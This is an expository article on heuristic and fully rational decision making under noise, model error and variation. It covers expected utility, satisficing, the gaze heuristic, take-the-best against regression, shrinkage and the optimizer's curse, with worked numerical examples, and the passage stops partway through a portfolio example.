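# Heuristic and fully rational decision making under noise and variation

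## What optimal and rule-of-thumb decisions are, and what disturbs them

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, an animal, a firm or a machine) should choose among acts when it is uncertain of their outcomes. Its standard answer is expected-utility maximisation, which means choosing the act whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. People mostly use heuristics, which are simpler procedures that deliberately ignore part of the available information or skip part of the computation. For example, a shopper might buy the usual brand without reading the other labels.

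Psychologists, economists and engineers have reported many cases in which a heuristic does better than the full calculation, mostly where the agent's information is noisy, its picture of the situation is wrong, or the situation changes. This is surprising because one would expect a heuristic at best to come close to the full calculation's result. Researchers still dispute how this can happen and whether the comparisons were fair to the optimiser.

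### Maximising expected utility

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, introduced the parts of a decision with an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. These are the acts. The states are the ways the world might be, here a good egg or a rotten one. Each act has a consequence in each state: a rotten egg in the bowl ruins the other five, while the saucer saves them at the price of some washing-up. The expected utility of an act a is then

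EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), summed over all states s,

where P(s) is the probability of state s and u(a, s) is the utility of what the act leads to in that state. Savage put no numbers on the omelet. Suppose the cook values a six-egg omelet at 6 and a five-egg one at 5, takes off half a point for washing a saucer, counts a ruined omelet as 0 and does not mind wasting an egg.

| Act | Utility, good egg | Utility, rotten egg | Expected utility, 2% rotten | 10% rotten | 30% rotten |
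|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 | 5.88 | 5.40 | 4.20 |
| Break into saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.48 | 5.40 | 5.20 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If 2% of eggs are rotten, the cook should use the bowl, which has an expected utility of 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × 0 = 5.88. If more than 10% are rotten, the saucer is better. To decide this way, the cook needs a complete list of acts and states, a probability for every state and a utility for every consequence, and must then calculate the expected utilities.

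The usual justification for maximising this particular average is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. An agent choosing between gambles with known probabilities chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if it meets three conditions. First, it can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never form a cycle. Second, if it ranks one gamble above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good to it as the second. Third, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses its preference between them. Savage extended the result to agents that have to supply the probabilities themselves.

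These axioms require only consistency. The economist Ken Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that they do not require accurate beliefs, since a roulette player who feels lucky can bet consistently on false probabilities. Similarly, a cook who is convinced, without evidence, that only one egg in fifty is rotten can satisfy every axiom and still ruin many omelets.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

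In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon found no evidence that people perform, or could perform, such calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a standard of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have, and soon afterwards named it bounded rationality.

Simon's main example is a person selling a house, who receives offers one after another and must accept or refuse each before the next arrives. The seller sets an aspiration level, a price that counts as good enough, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Choosing the first good-enough option instead of searching for the best is called satisficing. The aspiration level rises if acceptable offers come easily and falls if none come, so the search usually ends in a sale.

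An optimising seller can do better but has to know much more. Simon showed in an appendix that the best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect from refusing that day and choosing optimally afterwards. The seller calculates it backwards from the last day. Suppose that one offer comes on each of three days, that $12,000, $15,000 and $18,000 are equally likely each time, and that the seller must take the third day's offer. Waiting for the third day is worth $15,000 on average, so the seller should refuse $12,000 on the second day. That makes reaching the second day worth $16,000, so the seller should accept only $18,000 on the first. This policy brings in $16,667 on average.

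A satisficer who takes the first offer of at least $15,000 gets $16,333, about 2% less than under the optimal policy. The result depends heavily on the aspiration level: $18,000 would happen to match the optimum, while $12,000 would yield only $15,000. But the optimal policy requires the probabilities of all offers on all future days, which hardly any real seller has. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers received, without calculating probabilities.

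Looking for a good option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for a good move, he cut the lines to examine in two such positions to fewer than a hundred each.

Whether a shortcut of this kind works depends on where the agent uses it. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, the psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) complain that most readers forgot this half of Simon's idea. Simon developed it in 1956 with imaginary organisms that forage by simple rules and do well because of how their surroundings are arranged. Todd and Gigerenzer also object to a common reading of bounded rationality as optimisation with search costs added, in which the agent stops looking for information once the cost of looking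 exceeds the benefit. To apply that rule exactly, an agent must know the value of information it has not yet seen, which can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem.

### Small worlds and large ones

Savage saw the same difficulty within the theory and described it with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent that followed the first completely would compare every possible policy for the rest of its life, under every state of the world that might matter, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even planning a picnic this way was beyond human power. The practical course is to apply the theory to a small world, a situation simplified until the agent can list everything relevant in it. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where it is always feasible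 to look before leaping, and a large world as one with some bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them.

Savage could give no general criteria for choosing a small world, and left the choice to judgment and experience. The case of Jones, who is choosing between a sedan and a convertible at the same price, shows the difficulty. In the small world each car is a sure outcome, but in what Savage called the grand world each is a gamble. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if illness in the family is about to use up the money.

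Savage used "utterly ridiculous" to describe planning a whole life at once, and he went on to defend looking before leaping as the proper subject of study. Binmore, and Gigerenzer (2021) in *Embodied Heuristics*, stretch the text a little when they take the phrase as a verdict on using the theory outside small worlds. Binmore's argument does not depend on the quotation, however. Savage expected agents to test their probabilities by asking what they would believe after each piece of news that might arrive, and to revise them until the answers were consistent. In a large world nobody can go through all the possible news beforehand, so when something unforeseen happens, an agent may have good reason to rethink its probabilities from the start instead of updating the old ones by rule.

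### Catching a ball

A fielder running to catch a high ball can replace a long computation with a heuristic. To calculate where the ball will land, the fielder would have to estimate its initial speed, angle and mass, and account for air resistance, wind and spin. According to Gigerenzer, skilled players use the gaze heuristic instead. When the ball is already high in the air, the fielder watches it while running and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. While the ball is still climbing, the fielder runs so that its image rises at a constant rate. If the image rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, who must run back. If the rise slows down, the ball will land in front of the fielder.

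The physicist Seville Chapman found the geometry behind the second version, which Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, restate and extend. Leave out air resistance, and let the ball stay up for a time T. Its height at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Now let the fielder run so that the tangent of the angle of gaze, which is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, grows evenly with time, as ct for some constant c. The horizontal distance is then

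½gt(T − t) ÷ ct = g(T − t) / 2c,

and this shrinks steadily to zero at t = T, the moment the ball comes down. The fielder arrives with the ball and needs to know neither g nor T nor the landing point. The angle itself grows throughout the flight, and McLeod, Reed and Dienes point out that efficient interception requires this. Holding it constant is a workable simplification, but not an efficient way to run.

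Höfer and colleagues simulated this strategy against a controller that estimates the ball's position and velocity, predicts where it will land and steers there. The predicting controller did better under random noise, but the angle strategy did better when air resistance slowed the ball and the controller's model left it out. As Gigerenzer argues, the heuristic spares the fielder every error in measuring the trajectory. However, the fielder still has to measure how fast an angle is changing, and taking the difference between two noisy readings a moment apart magnifies their noise.

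### Four disturbances, and what robust means

One of the two ball-catching methods does better under random noise and the other when a force is missing, which is a good reason not to group all the agent's troubles together as "uncertainty". Observations may be noisy, as when the fielder misreads an angle or the cook judges a farm's eggs from the first half-dozen. More observations reduce this error, but they don't reduce errors in the agent's own processing, as when it miscalculates or carries out a different act from the one it chose.

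Model error is a difference between the situation the agent assumes and the one it is in, as when a trajectory formula ignores air resistance. Fitting the same wrong formula to more data does not remove the error. Variation is change in the environment, from place to place or over time. A seller who learned what offers to expect before house prices fell has accurate knowledge of a market that no longer exists. Relying on old data does harm in this case, even though it helps against noise.

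A decision procedure is robust if it still performs acceptably when the assumptions behind the decision are wrong by some stated amount. It is brittle if it performs well when the assumptions hold but badly after a small departure from them. The difference can be seen by plotting performance against the size of the error. Suppose one cook assumes that 2% of eggs are rotten and so breaks an egg straight into the bowl, while another follows the rule of always using a saucer first, whatever the date on the carton. If the 2% is right, the first cook scores 5.88 and the second 5.48. Each further percentage point of rotten eggs lowers the first cook's score by 0.06 and the second's by 0.01. The scores are equal when the true rate is 10%, eight points above the assumed one, and at 30% the second cook leads by a full point. Which method is better depends on how large an error is likely, so a claim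 of robustness is informative only if it specifies the error and its size.

A small drop in performance also doesn't guarantee a high worst case. Throwing the egg away yields 5 at every rate of rottenness, so its performance never drops. But using the saucer is better at every rate between 2% and 30%, where it yields at least 5.20.

### Two reasons to use a heuristic, and two kinds of optimiser

The conventional defence of heuristics is the accuracy-effort trade-off. Gathering information and computing take time and effort, so an agent accepts a somewhat less accurate decision to save them. The house seller who gives up $333 on average to avoid the calculation makes this trade-off. On this view, the optimum remains the ideal for anyone who could think without effort, although the formal theory does not account for the effort of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Savage's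 observation that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) makes the much stronger claim that even when information and computation are free, there is typically a point beyond which more of either makes decisions less accurate. They attribute these "less-is-more effects" to the statistics of learning from limited data. They do not argue that the agent that knows least decides best. But if they are right, even an agent with unlimited time would have reason to ignore some of what it knows, and this is the claim that calls expected-utility maximisation into question as a guide to action.

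Much then depends on what sort of optimiser the heuristic has beaten. A plug-in optimiser estimates the unknown quantities and then optimises as if the estimates were exact. A full Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to everything it is unsure of, including its model, and maximises expected utility across all the possibilities. Suppose the cook thinks it 60% likely that the eggs are fresh, with 2% rotten, and 40% likely that they come from an old batch with 30% rotten. A plug-in cook assumes the likelier rate, 2%, and uses the bowl. A Bayesian cook averages over both possibilities, gets a 13.2% chance that this egg is rotten, and uses the saucer, as the kitchen rule prescribes, because its expected utility is 5.37 against 5.21 for the bowl. Plugging in the average rate would have led to the same choice, because expected utility here is linear in the rate. Where it is not linear, even a plug-in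 optimiser with the right average can choose wrongly. Defenders of the full Bayesian agent suspect that heuristics have beaten only optimisers that left something out.

Optimal and rule-of-thumb decisions can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Fielders catch the ball on the run and sometimes follow a slight arc, whereas someone who had calculated the landing point would sprint straight there and wait. Gigerenzer counts this as evidence for the gaze heuristic. *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) describes a simulated fielder that optimises while accounting for its uncertainty about the ball's position. The paper reports that the simulated fielder's movements satisfy all the angle rules previously proposed for human fielders, although the model neither measures nor represents any of those angles. A real fielder's path may therefore count against a calculation of the landing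 point that treats the ball's estimated position as certain, but it cannot by itself show that the fielder is using a heuristic.

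## Learning from few noisy observations

An agent that estimates many quantities from few observations gets each of them somewhat wrong. Together, these errors can do more harm than leaving some of the quantities out. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain their less-is-more effects this way.

### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton drew two curves through London's daily temperatures in the year 2000. A cubic, which has four adjustable coefficients, rises to a summer peak and then falls slightly faster. A polynomial of degree 12, with thirteen coefficients, also follows the fluctuations from month to month. They then took random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials of increasing degree to each sample by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The higher the degree, the better the curve matched the 30 days, but degree 4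 predicted new observations best. The extra coefficients in higher-degree polynomials fitted the noise in the sample as well as its pattern, which statisticians call overfitting.

Nobody knows London's true seasonal curve. To find out where the errors came from, the two psychologists therefore invented a place whose true curve is a cubic. In a later chapter, Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias*, give the details: each thermometer reading carries a random error with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2°F. Imagine drawing one sample of 30 readings after another and fitting a curve to each. Let h(x) be the true temperature on day x, ŷ(x) the prediction from one fitted curve, and m(x) the average of these predictions over all the samples. The average squared error in predicting a new reading y is then

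E[(y − ŷ(x))²] = (m(x) − h(x))² + E[(ŷ(x) − m(x))²] + σ²,

or squared bias plus variance plus noise. Bias is the error of the average prediction. A straight line cannot bend at the summer peak, so its average is wrong however many samples one draws. Variance is the scatter of the individual curves around their average, and it measures how much the prediction depends on which 30 days the agent happened to see. Noise is the error in the new reading itself, here 4, which no method can remove. The three terms simply add up because the scatter averages out to zero and the error in the new reading has nothing to do with the old sample.

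In the invented place, polynomials of degree 1 and 2 are biased. Those of degree 3 or higher are unbiased because they can reproduce the cubic by setting any extra coefficients to zero. But each added coefficient increases the variance. On the sampled days, the variance of a least-squares fit averages σ² × p / n, where p is the number of coefficients and n the number of observations. That is 4 × 4 / 30 = 0.53 for the cubic and 4 × 11 / 30 = 1.47 for degree 10, and away from the sampled days the degree-10 curve can swing much more widely. In the simulation, the cubic predicted best, and the quadratic did better than the degree-10 polynomial even though it cannot match the true curve's shape.

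In the formula, variance shrinks as observations accumulate and grows with the noise, while the bias from assuming a fixed, wrong shape stays about the same. A rigid method therefore has its best chance of outperforming a more flexible one when observations are few and noisy.

### Tallying and take-the-best

In most tests of this idea, an agent infers which of two objects has the higher value on some criterion, such as which of two towns has more inhabitants. The agent has a list of cues, facts that may help predict the criterion. An agent that uses tallying looks up all the cues, counts how many favour each object, and picks the object with the higher count. It needs to know whether each cue indicates a higher or lower value, but not how much the cue matters.

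Take-the-best bases each decision on a single cue. It requires an order of cues, which the agent gets from past cases by calculating each cue's validity:

validity = number of correct inferences from the cue ÷ number of pairs in which the cue allows an inference.

A cue allows an inference if the two objects differ on it. The heuristic then has three rules:

1. Search: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
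2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Decision: pick the object that this cue favours.

Take two invented towns, Aston and Belford, and four cues with a record from earlier pairs.

| Cue | Correct in earlier pairs | Validity | Aston | Belford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | no | no |
| University | 24 of 30 | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Football club | 21 of 30 | 0.70 | no | yes |
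| Motorway | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | no | yes |

With take-the-best, the agent finds that neither town has an airport, checks for a university next, and picks Aston without looking at the remaining cues. With tallying, the agent picks Belford, because two cues favor it and only one favors Aston.

If the cues err independently of one another, an agent can combine them by multiplying their odds. The university gives odds of 4 to 1 for Aston. The football club (7 to 3) and the motorway (13 to 7) together give 13 to 3, or about 4.3 to 1, for Belford, so using all three cues narrowly favours Belford. If the motorway's validity were 0.60 instead of 0.65, the odds for Belford would drop to 3.5 to 1, and the university cue alone would give the better answer. The estimate of 0.65 comes from only 20 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.11, so nobody could be confident that Belford is the better choice.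 Katsikopoulos and Martignon proved the general result, cited by Gigerenzer and Brighton, that with independent cues take-the-best is optimal if the odds from each cue exceed the combined odds from all the cues below it.

The two heuristics suit different states of knowledge. *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022) describes a model that learns how to decide while using limited computational resources. The model comes to rely on one reason when it has the correct ranking of the cues and on equal weights when it has only their directions. When it has neither, it uses weighted combinations of several cues.

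### When equal weights beat fitted weights

The usual rival to these heuristics is multiple regression, which predicts the criterion from a weighted sum of the cues and chooses the weights by least squares. A small example shows how many observations it needs to overtake equal weights. Suppose that the truth is

y = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ + noise,

where both cues are standardised (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1) and uncorrelated, and the noise has a variance of 1. An agent that knows the overall scale but not the individual weights could simply use 0.5 and 0.5. Its prediction is then off by 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, apart from the noise, which comes to a squared bias of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. It estimates nothing, so its variance is zero. Regression is right on average but has to estimate two weights, and this adds a variance of about 2/n.

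Equal weights and regression have the same total error when 2/n = 0.02, at about 100 observations. With 20 observations, the total error is 1.02 for equal weights and about 1.10 for regression. With 1,000, regression has the lower error, 1.002 compared with 1.02, provided that the source of the data has not changed in the meantime.

If the two cues have a correlation of 0.8, the squared bias of equal weights falls to 0.01 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.004, because when two cues rise and fall together, it matters little which gets more weight. Regression's error from estimating the weights is still about 2/n, so the break-even point rises to about 500 observations. More noise also raises the break-even point, to about 400 observations if the noise variance is 4 and the cues are uncorrelated.

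Other changes favour regression. An agent that doesn't know the overall scale must estimate it, which adds about 1/n to the error of equal weights and halves the break-even point to 50 observations. If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the squared bias of equal weights rises to 0.32, and regression overtakes them after about ten observations. So equal weights are a good choice only if the agent has reason to think that no cue matters far more than the others.

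### Tests on real data

The psychologist Robyn Dawes did much to make equal weights respectable. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared predictions from equal weights with those from regression in several studies. The table below gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes for the three sets of real people.

| Outcome | People and cues | Equal weights | Regression, data used for fitting | Regression, new data |
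|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 cues | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students, 10 cues | .60 | .69 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students, 3 cues | .48 | .54 | .38 |

The last two columns show overfitting. For the students, regression predicted new data much less accurately than the data used to fit its weights, and less accurately than equal weights did. With 861 patients, regression was just as accurate on new data and clearly beat equal weights. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 observations per cue to do better than equal weights on new data. The Illinois study had only nine per cue. In the Oregon study, regression was fitted to half the sample, or about 18 observations per cue, and still lost by a wide margin. Dawes lists the Illinois students twice because two groups of judges had predicted their grades,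 so the often-cited three wins for equal weights come from two sets of students.

Even random weights did fairly well in these studies, as long as each had the right sign. Over 10,000 random draws, the average correlation was .51 for the Illinois grades and .39 for the Oregon ratings. This is because weights near the best ones produce almost the same predictions, which decision researchers call a flat maximum. In the worked example with uncorrelated cues, predictions from equal weights correlate at 0.98 with those from the true weights. But someone must first choose relevant cues, know their directions and put them on a common scale. Dawes points out that adding raw test scores in the hundreds to grade averages between 3 and 4 would be nonsensical. Tallying therefore relies on an expert's knowledge of the signs, which a regression may have to estimate from the data.

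Gigerenzer and Brighton note another imbalance in these early comparisons. The researchers cross-validated regression, fitting it to one part of the data and testing it on the rest, but did not do the same for tallying. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by cross-validating both methods, along with take-the-best, on 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to infer which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known data best, but on new data take-the-best was the most accurate on average, followed by tallying and then regression. Take-the-best also used an average of only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for each of the others. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression.

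According to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, take-the-best either beat regression or matched it, depending on how the researchers set up the comparison. Even matching regression is impressive, because take-the-best uses less than a third of the cues.

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, compared take-the-best with more flexible competitors: a small neural network, two methods that compare each new case with stored examples, and C4.5, which builds decision trees. The task was to infer which of two German cities is larger, using nine cues. The 83 cities give 83 × 82 = 6,806 comparisons, counting each pair in both orders. They trained each method on some of these comparisons and tested it on all of them. Take-the-best led when the training data were limited and was slightly behind when the methods had seen most of the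 comparisons. All the scores were close together, so Chater and colleagues concluded that the task was a poor way of telling the methods apart.

The full set of 6,806 comparisons includes cases the methods have already seen, so testing on all of them rewards memorisation. The effect is greatest with large training sets, where take-the-best had fallen behind. In 2006 Brighton repeated the contest with cross-validation, and take-the-best predicted more accurately than every rival at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this result was typical across 20 data sets. Chater and colleagues had noticed the same danger in one of their own methods. Adjusting more of its parameters gave a modest improvement, which vanished on comparisons it had not seen. The reanalysis therefore removes the main evidence that complex methods do better on this task when data are plentiful. However,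 even all 83 cities are a small sample by modern standards, so the task provides little evidence about what happens with thousands of independent cases.

### Why ignoring dependencies between cues can help

Cues usually overlap. In the city data, the correlations between them range from −.25 to .54. Towns with a university may also tend to have a motorway, in which case the motorway adds little once the agent knows about the university. Take-the-best ignores this overlap because it ranks each cue by its record over all pairs.

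A variant called greedy take-the-best accounts for overlap between cues. After choosing the first cue, the agent recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that the first cue left undecided, and it repeats this after each further choice. The recalculated validities better reflect what each cue will contribute when it is used, but they are estimated from fewer and fewer pairs. Suppose there are 100 training pairs and each cue separates half of the pairs it is applied to. Ordinary validity is estimated from about 50 pairs for every cue, whereas greedy validity is estimated from about 12 pairs for the third cue and 6 for the fourth. For a true validity of 0.70, the standard error is 0.06 with 50 pairs, 0.13 with 12 and 0.19 with 6, so the order of the later cues depends partly on chance.

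Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this one change to the search rule reduced take-the-best's performance in the city task to the level of competing complex methods. This is strong evidence for their explanation, since the two versions are otherwise identical. They also mention naive Bayes, a standard statistical classifier that assumes all cues are independent and often outperforms more sophisticated methods even when that assumption is false.

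However, ignoring dependencies can also increase variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which each object is a number and its cues are the digits of that number in binary notation. With three cues, for example, the object worth 5 has the cue values 1, 0, 1. The first digit on which two binary numbers differ determines which is larger, so take-the-best is unbiased here and makes no mistakes if it has the digits in the right order. But when it had to learn the order from samples, it did worse than its greedy version.

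The reason is how far apart the validities are. When two numbers differ in the digit at position j, the larger one has the 1 there with probability ½ + 1/2ʲ. For six digits, the validities are therefore 1, 0.75, 0.63, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.52. The last few are so close together that a small sample will often put them in the wrong order. In the greedy version, once the first digit has decided all the pairs it can, the second digit is right every time on the remaining pairs and the third only 75% of the time. The same gap reappears at each later step, which makes the right order much easier to find.

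Take-the-best beat its greedy version in a second artificial environment, where every cue is perfectly valid and the cues are highly correlated. Bias contributed almost nothing to either result. Knowing that a heuristic is unbiased in an environment is therefore not enough to predict that it will do well there. One also has to know how hard its settings are to learn from the available sample.

### Stronger rivals than ordinary regression

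Statisticians have long known that ordinary regression overfits small samples and have developed methods to prevent this, so outperforming it may be a weak test of take-the-best. To address this, Brighton and Gigerenzer compared take-the-best with other methods on four of the 20 data sets, covering city populations, house prices, the biodiversity of Galápagos islands and mammal lifespans. These methods included C4.5, which prunes its decision trees to combat overfitting, and CART, which tends to build even smaller trees. Take-the-best outperformed them at most or all sample sizes. It also outperformed the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer from the most similar known case.

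This shows that the heuristic can beat more than plain regression, but in other studies it did not beat its rivals. Chater and colleagues cite simulations of the city task by Persson and Juslin, in which two other methods did better than take-the-best when data were scarce. These were PROBEX, which relies on stored examples, and ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights and so pulls them toward zero. They also cite work from Gigerenzer's own laboratory in which take-the-best, despite its simplicity, did nearly as well as naive Bayes and a Bayesian network, which learns the dependencies between cues, but did not beat either.

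Ridge regression is a form of shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate toward a default value to reduce its variance. The worked example with uncorrelated cues shows what shrinkage can gain. Take weights that lie a fraction k of the way from equal weights to the regression weights. Their extra error is about

(1 − k)² × 0.02 + k² × 2/n.

With 100 observations, equal weights (k = 0) and regression (k = 1) both have a loss of 0.02, while a mixture halfway between them (k = 1/2) has a loss of 0.01. With 20 observations, the best mixture is a sixth of the way from equal weights to regression (k = 1/6). Its loss is 0.017, compared with 0.02 for equal weights and 0.10 for regression. Some mixture beats both extremes for any number of observations, but with little data it improves only slightly on equal weights. An agent that has to estimate k from the same few observations may lose that improvement.

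The default matters at least as much as the amount of shrinkage. If the agent shrinks both weights toward zero instead of 0.5, its extra error at 20 observations is 0.084 even with the best possible k, four times that of equal weights. Tallying does well here because its default is close to the true weights. Some researchers therefore describe such heuristics as Bayesian inference with extreme prior beliefs.

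The straw-man complaint is partly right. Methods with low variance do better when data are scarce, and heuristics are one family of such methods. Brighton and Gigerenzer accept this when they list ridge regression among the established models that reduce variance by using a misspecified form. The evidence is much stronger against an agent that fits all its weights freely and then treats them as correct, as a plug-in optimiser does, than against one that sensibly constrains its estimates.

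### Letting the amount of data set the level of detail

Heuristics need some data too, at least to find the directions or the order of the cues. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) studied how quickly this happens for tallying, single-cue rules, and rules that go through the cues one by one, as take-the-best does. Using mathematical analysis and 63 natural data sets, Şimşek and Buckmann found that a few training examples already bring substantial progress. *On Learning Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2017) examined how further examples change the variance of a heuristic's estimates. This led to a new family of heuristics that includes both tallying and the cue-by-cue rules, so an agent doesn't have to commit to either.

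The economists Al-Najjar and Pai reach a related conclusion about decisions in general. They model a decision maker who could use a rule that responds to every detail of the available information, but who draws conclusions from data by classical statistical methods and wants those conclusions to be robust. To avoid overfitting, this decision maker chooses a coarser rule that treats many situations alike. How coarse the rule should be depends mainly on the amount of data.

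Suppose a lender knows ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant and has records of 2,000 past loans. A rule that uses every combination of facts distinguishes 1,024 types of applicant, with about two past loans for each. If the true default rate is 10%, an estimate from two loans has a standard error of 21 percentage points. A rule that uses only three of the facts distinguishes eight types, with about 250 loans each, and the standard error falls to about 2 points. The coarser rule groups together applicants who really differ, but the lender can trust its estimates. With two million records, the finer rule would be usable too.

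In Al-Najjar and Pai's model, the decision maker may choose a coarser rule when the stakes rise. If people used simple rules only to save effort, we would expect them to choose finer rules for more important decisions, which justify more work.

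## Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates

Estimation errors do further harm when an agent uses its estimates to pick the best of several options, as expected-utility maximisation requires. The agent tends to overestimate the option it ranks highest, even if its estimates are not too high on average.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a company is choosing between two equally profitable projects. Each estimate of profit is equally likely to be $1 million too high or $1 million too low, so neither is biased. The company picks the project with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, the estimate for the chosen project is $1 million too high unless both estimates are too low, which happens 25% of the time. On average, it is therefore $500,000 too high.

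Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and calculated its size for normally distributed errors. If all options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. An agent that considers more options without estimating them more accurately should therefore expect its chosen option to fall further short of its estimate.

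Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options with unequal true values. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high. The agent therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Since the error for the best option averages zero, the average overestimate of the chosen option is at least zero.

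The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. The table shows three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with a standard error of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, traced this figure to an error in their simulation. The curse therefore shrinks more slowly as the gap widens than the original article indicated. The curse is also smaller when the estimates share errors. If a company compares several ways to develop one oil field and misjudges the amount of oil, all the estimates rise or fall together and the ranking stays the same.

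An overestimate doesn't by itself lead to a bad choice. When all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent knows nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate still has the highest expected value, even though the agent expects too much from it.

### Correcting for unreliable estimates

To correct an estimate, the agent needs to know what options of this kind are usually worth. Let their true values have a mean of m and a variance of τ², and let the estimate x have an error variance of s². Shrinkage replaces x with m + k(x − m), where k is between 0 and 1. The new estimate misses a fraction 1 − k of the option's true distance from the mean, but keeps only a fraction k of the original error. Its average squared error is

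(1 − k)²τ² + k²s²,

which is smallest at k = τ² / (τ² + s²). The formula for mixing equal weights with regression weights had the same form. The corrected estimate is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²).

If true values and errors are normally distributed, this is exactly the average true value of options with that estimate, which Bayesians call the posterior mean. Because it takes the observed estimate into account, it stays right on average whichever option the agent selects. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by their posterior means.

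Suppose that options are worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 has k = 4/5 and becomes 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6. An estimate of 12 with a standard error of 4 has k = 4/20 and becomes 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so the option with the lower original estimate is the better choice.

The order changed because the two estimates differ in reliability. If both had a standard error of 4, they would be corrected to 8.4 and 8.8, and the second would still be higher. When m and k are the same for every option, the correction moves the estimates closer together but keeps their order. An option whose value is known exactly is the most reliable kind. A certain 9 looks worse than the uncertain 12 but is better than the corrected 8.8. An agent that refuses to consider options with little evidence would make the right choice in both cases without any calculation.

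Ben-Haim, who prefers a worst-case method, asks where the agent is supposed to get the probabilities. The choice can depend on them, since in the example the option with the estimate of 12 would be the better choice if the true values had a standard deviation above 3.7 instead of 2. Part of the answer is that the agent can learn about the prior from the options themselves. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. For example, if ten estimates have a variance of 5 and each has an error variance of 1, the true values have a variance of about 4. But with only ten options, this figure could easily be off by half.

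### Why optimised portfolios magnify errors

Investors meet the curse in an acute form because they choose among all possible ways of dividing their money. In the model that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor cares only about the mean and variance of a portfolio's return. Let w be the list of fractions of wealth invested in each asset, μ the list of expected returns above the risk-free rate, and C the covariance matrix, which holds each asset's variance and its covariance with every other asset. The investor chooses w to maximise

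wᵀμ − (γ/2) wᵀCw,

which is the expected return minus a penalty for variance. The number γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The solution is w = C⁻¹μ / γ. With a single asset this is just μ / (γσ²), so a higher expected return or a lower variance calls for a larger investment.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, show how badly this can go wrong. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. Now suppose that the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. With equal volatilities, the formula makes the two weights proportional to

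9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

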